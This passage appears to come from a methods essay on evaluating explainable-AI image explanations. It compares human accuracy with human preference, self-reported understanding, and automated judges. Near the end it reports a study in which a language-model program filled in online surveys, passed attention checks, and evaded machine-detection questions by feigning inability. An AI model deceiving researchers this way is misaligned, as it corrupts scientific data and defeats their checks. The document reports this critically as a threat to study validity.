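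A test and a vote can give very different results, as they did in *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026). The paper's method divides a picture into shapes, such as a small circle or a large elongated region, and estimates how much each shape contributes to the classifier's score. Participants first saw a heatmap beside a picture with everything hidden except the most important region. They identified the object by choosing from four categories and "Not sure". The visible region had the same area for each of the four methods in the study, so no method could do well just by showing more of the picture.

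Afterwards the participants saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the one or two heatmaps that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

| Method | Named the object correctly | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not reported |

Grad-CAM has the highest accuracy and the lowest reported preference. Its lead over MorphoSHAP in accuracy could easily be due to chance. If the 976 trials were split evenly between the methods, the uncertainty in that difference is about five percentage points either way. MorphoSHAP leads in preference by 45 points, but the qualities that made people prefer its heatmaps did not help them recognise the object.

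The study's reported figures are slightly inconsistent. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the number of participants as 43 in one place and 42 in another, and 43 people judging 20 pictures each would make 860 trials, not the reported 976. The three published preference shares add up to almost 100%, which leaves nothing for the fourth method. They also call the naming task forward simulation, but participants named the object in the photograph and did not predict the classifier's answer. The two answers can differ, because a person can recognise a dog from its head while the classifier, shown the same head, outputs "cat".

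### Do people know how well they understand?

Asking participants whether they understand the system might work better than asking which picture is nicer. Two studies compared such answers with what the same people could do, and neither result is encouraging.

The experiments in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

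In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision while looking at the explanation. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation. But they trusted the AI more when it showed examples (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would prefer that version.

In the other experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help them. This time, most of the 65 people who saw explanations (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more (3.68 against 3.44). When the AI was right, the two types of explanation worked about equally well. When it was wrong, people who saw example plates answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredient lists.

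People preferred the type of explanation that made them worse at catching mistakes. They rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations about the same for both types, so those ratings didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

The reversal is a problem for some performance tests as well as for ratings. Predicting the AI's decision has right and wrong answers, but this task also failed to reveal the difference that appeared when people made the decision themselves. Measured scores are safer evidence than opinions only for the task on which they were measured.

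van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared self-reports with performance person by person. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and were using a program that advised them on their insulin dose. A third of them got explanations in the form of rules ("if the temperature were above 30 degrees, the advice would be a normal dose"), a third got similar past cases, and a third got no explanation. In a later test without explanations, they predicted the program's advice in new situations and picked the factor that had decided it. They also answered eight questions about how well they understood the system.

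The eight answers agreed closely with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which researchers usually report to show that a questionnaire is reliable, was 0.904 (the maximum is 1). But self-reported understanding had almost no correlation with success at predicting the advice (−0.007), and its correlation with picking the right factor (0.192) was not statistically significant. The questionnaire gave consistent results, but it doesn't seem to have measured understanding.

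These correlations are imprecise because so few people took part. Rough 95% intervals are −0.3 to 0.3 for the first and −0.1 to 0.46 for the second, so a modest relationship is possible. On average, people who had seen rules rated their understanding higher than people without explanations, and they were also better at picking the decisive factor, although not at predicting the advice. Ratings might therefore sometimes show which method helps on average, even if they are almost no use for identifying who has understood.

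In a second experiment, 45 other people made the dosing decisions themselves, with advice from a program that was right two thirds of the time. Those who saw explanations followed the advice more often but did not make significantly more correct decisions. People's judgments of how well they could tell good advice from bad were again nearly unrelated to how well they decided (a correlation of 0.146).

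Neither study used animations like StylEx's, and people may judge their own understanding more accurately when it concerns a visible change in a picture than when it concerns an insulin program. But a two-option question takes about as long to answer as a rating, so I see no reason to assume they do.

### Letting a program take the test

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) goes further and replaces the participants in the unit task with a program. The program decides which of the two new pictures activates the unit strongly, using DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

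For each new picture, the program computes how similar it is to the strongly activating examples and subtracts how similar it is to the weakly activating ones. It chooses the picture with the larger result. The wider the gap between the two results, the more confident the answer is taken to be, and a narrow gap counts as nearly a guess. The unit's score is the average over many trials. These scores correlated well with those from earlier human experiments. The researchers also used them to predict which units people would find easy or hard, and confirmed the predictions with new participants. They could then score more than 70 million units from 835 models, too many for any human study.

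The StylEx task would need a different comparison because a participant has to match changes, and two faces may look nothing alike even though both gain glasses. A program could convert the original picture x and the altered picture x̃ into lists of numbers φ(x) and φ(x̃) and take the difference

d = φ(x̃) − φ(x).

If the glasses coordinate is coherent, d should point in a similar direction for every face. The program would compare each candidate's d with those of the two examples and pick the closer match.

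The obvious reason to replace these tasks is cost. Testing all 30 combinations of attribute and distractor with 100 sets of photographs and ten people per question takes 30,000 answers. The food study paid its participants two dollars for 24 questions. At that rate, the answers would cost about $2,500 before platform fees, which a well-funded laboratory can afford. But asking ten people 30 questions about each of StyleGAN2's 9,088 coordinates would cost more than $220,000, and the developers would have to pay again whenever they retrained the generator. A program could test every coordinate overnight and discard the incoherent ones before people saw them.

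### Letting a program describe the change

Programs can also do the verbal task. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VisDiff, which describes how one set of pictures differs from another. One model captions each picture, and a language model uses the captions to propose differences, such as "people wearing glasses". CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, then ranks the proposals by how well they separate the two sets. Given a set of original faces and a set of altered ones, VisDiff could in principle name a StylEx attribute.

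*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, to describe what changed between each image and its counterfactual. A language model then condenses many such descriptions into general hypotheses about the classifier. The method tests each hypothesis by editing new pictures accordingly and measuring the effect on the classifier's output.

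GIFT's last step checks whether changing the named feature by some other means also changes the classifier's output, which the StylEx verbal task never did. When 27 of 30 people write "eyebrow", the word could still be wrong because the coordinate's real effect comes from darker skin around the eyes. A test like GIFT's has a good chance of detecting this error.

An AI model's success at the task doesn't show whether a person would have seen the change. A neural network may pick up a faint texture that the generator leaves on every altered picture and use it to match the animations perfectly, while people see nothing. The network would then score high on exactly the attributes that a human test should reject. Adversarial examples are an extreme case of networks responding to changes that people can't see.

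A model can also miss changes that people see. A captioning model that summarises a portrait as "a smiling woman outdoors" won't mention that her eyebrows have become thicker, though most people watching the animation would notice at once. Models have improved much since 2024 and probably make this mistake less often, but their greater sensitivity raises the risk that they respond to texture people can't see.

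A model can also make the same errors as the system it evaluates. DiffEx used a CLIP-based classifier for faces and leaves, and its image generator belongs to a family that encodes instructions with CLIP's text encoder. VisDiff also uses CLIP to rank its descriptions. If the classifier, the generator and VisDiff all misinterpret a phrase in the same way, their results will be consistent but wrong.

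Augustin and colleagues found such misreadings by searching for pictures on which CLIP and an ordinary classifier disagreed as much as possible. CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", a waffle "waffle iron", and the words "space bar" in front of a starry background as the key on a keyboard. It also misclassified 14% of the test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. A CLIP-based judge would count an edit as adding a wooden spoon even if it had added only a table.

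One remedy is to use a judge from an unrelated family of models. A better one is to check the judge against people on a sample of the same trials, as Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel did for units. For StylEx, nearly all the human scores are above 0.9, so a program that always answered correctly would appear to match people closely. The sample would therefore have to include attributes that people often get wrong, such as the baseline's for cats and dogs, to check that the program fails on the same ones.

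Until somebody has done this, I would use a program to narrow thousands of coordinates down to a few, then test those few with people. The developer loses one explanation whenever the program wrongly rejects a coordinate, but the human test can still catch any that it wrongly accepts.

### Are the participants people?

Even in a test with human participants, some of the answers may now come from a machine. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 workers on Mechanical Turk, the platform that Lang and colleagues had used, to shorten abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes and trained a program to recognise machine-written text, and estimated from these that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

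Summarising a medical abstract is tedious and a chatbot does it in seconds, so participants are tempted to use one. The temptation is much smaller in the verbal task, because typing "glasses" is easier than uploading an animation. But someone who runs a program that fills in entire surveys still saves time on every question.

Westwood (2025) built such a program to see whether researchers would notice. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, he reports that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Some other questions were designed to expose machines by asking for something that a computer can do and most people can't, but the program got past these too by responding as if it couldn't do it.

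The food study excluded 28 people in its two online experiments for their answers to questions such as "What color is the sky?" This was a sensible way to catch careless clicking in 2020, but it would not screen out language models, since any of them can answer such a question.

The original StylEx study and both replications came out before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so their answers very probably came from people. Anyone who repeats the studies online today can't assume this, and AI answers would distort the verbal task more. In the forced-choice task, programs that guess would pull the score towards 50%, and programs that can see the animations would push it up, but each answer can at least be checked against a correct one. The verbal task measures agreement, and copies of one model tend to agree with each other. If 30% of people would write "teeth" and a fifth of the participants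 are programs that all write "teeth", the share rises to 44% and the attribute looks considerably clearer than it is.

In a later study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model on a summarising task when nobody mentioned language models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. Keystroke records can show whether a person typed or pasted an answer, but a program that controls the keyboard can imitate typing.

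The surest check is to know who the participants are. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited theirs from their institute's database and through advertisements, paid them 20 euros each and reimbursed their travel. The fee was ten times what the food study paid for its seven-minute prediction task, but at that rate a verbal task that needs 30 people for a few minutes would still cost only 600 euros plus travel.
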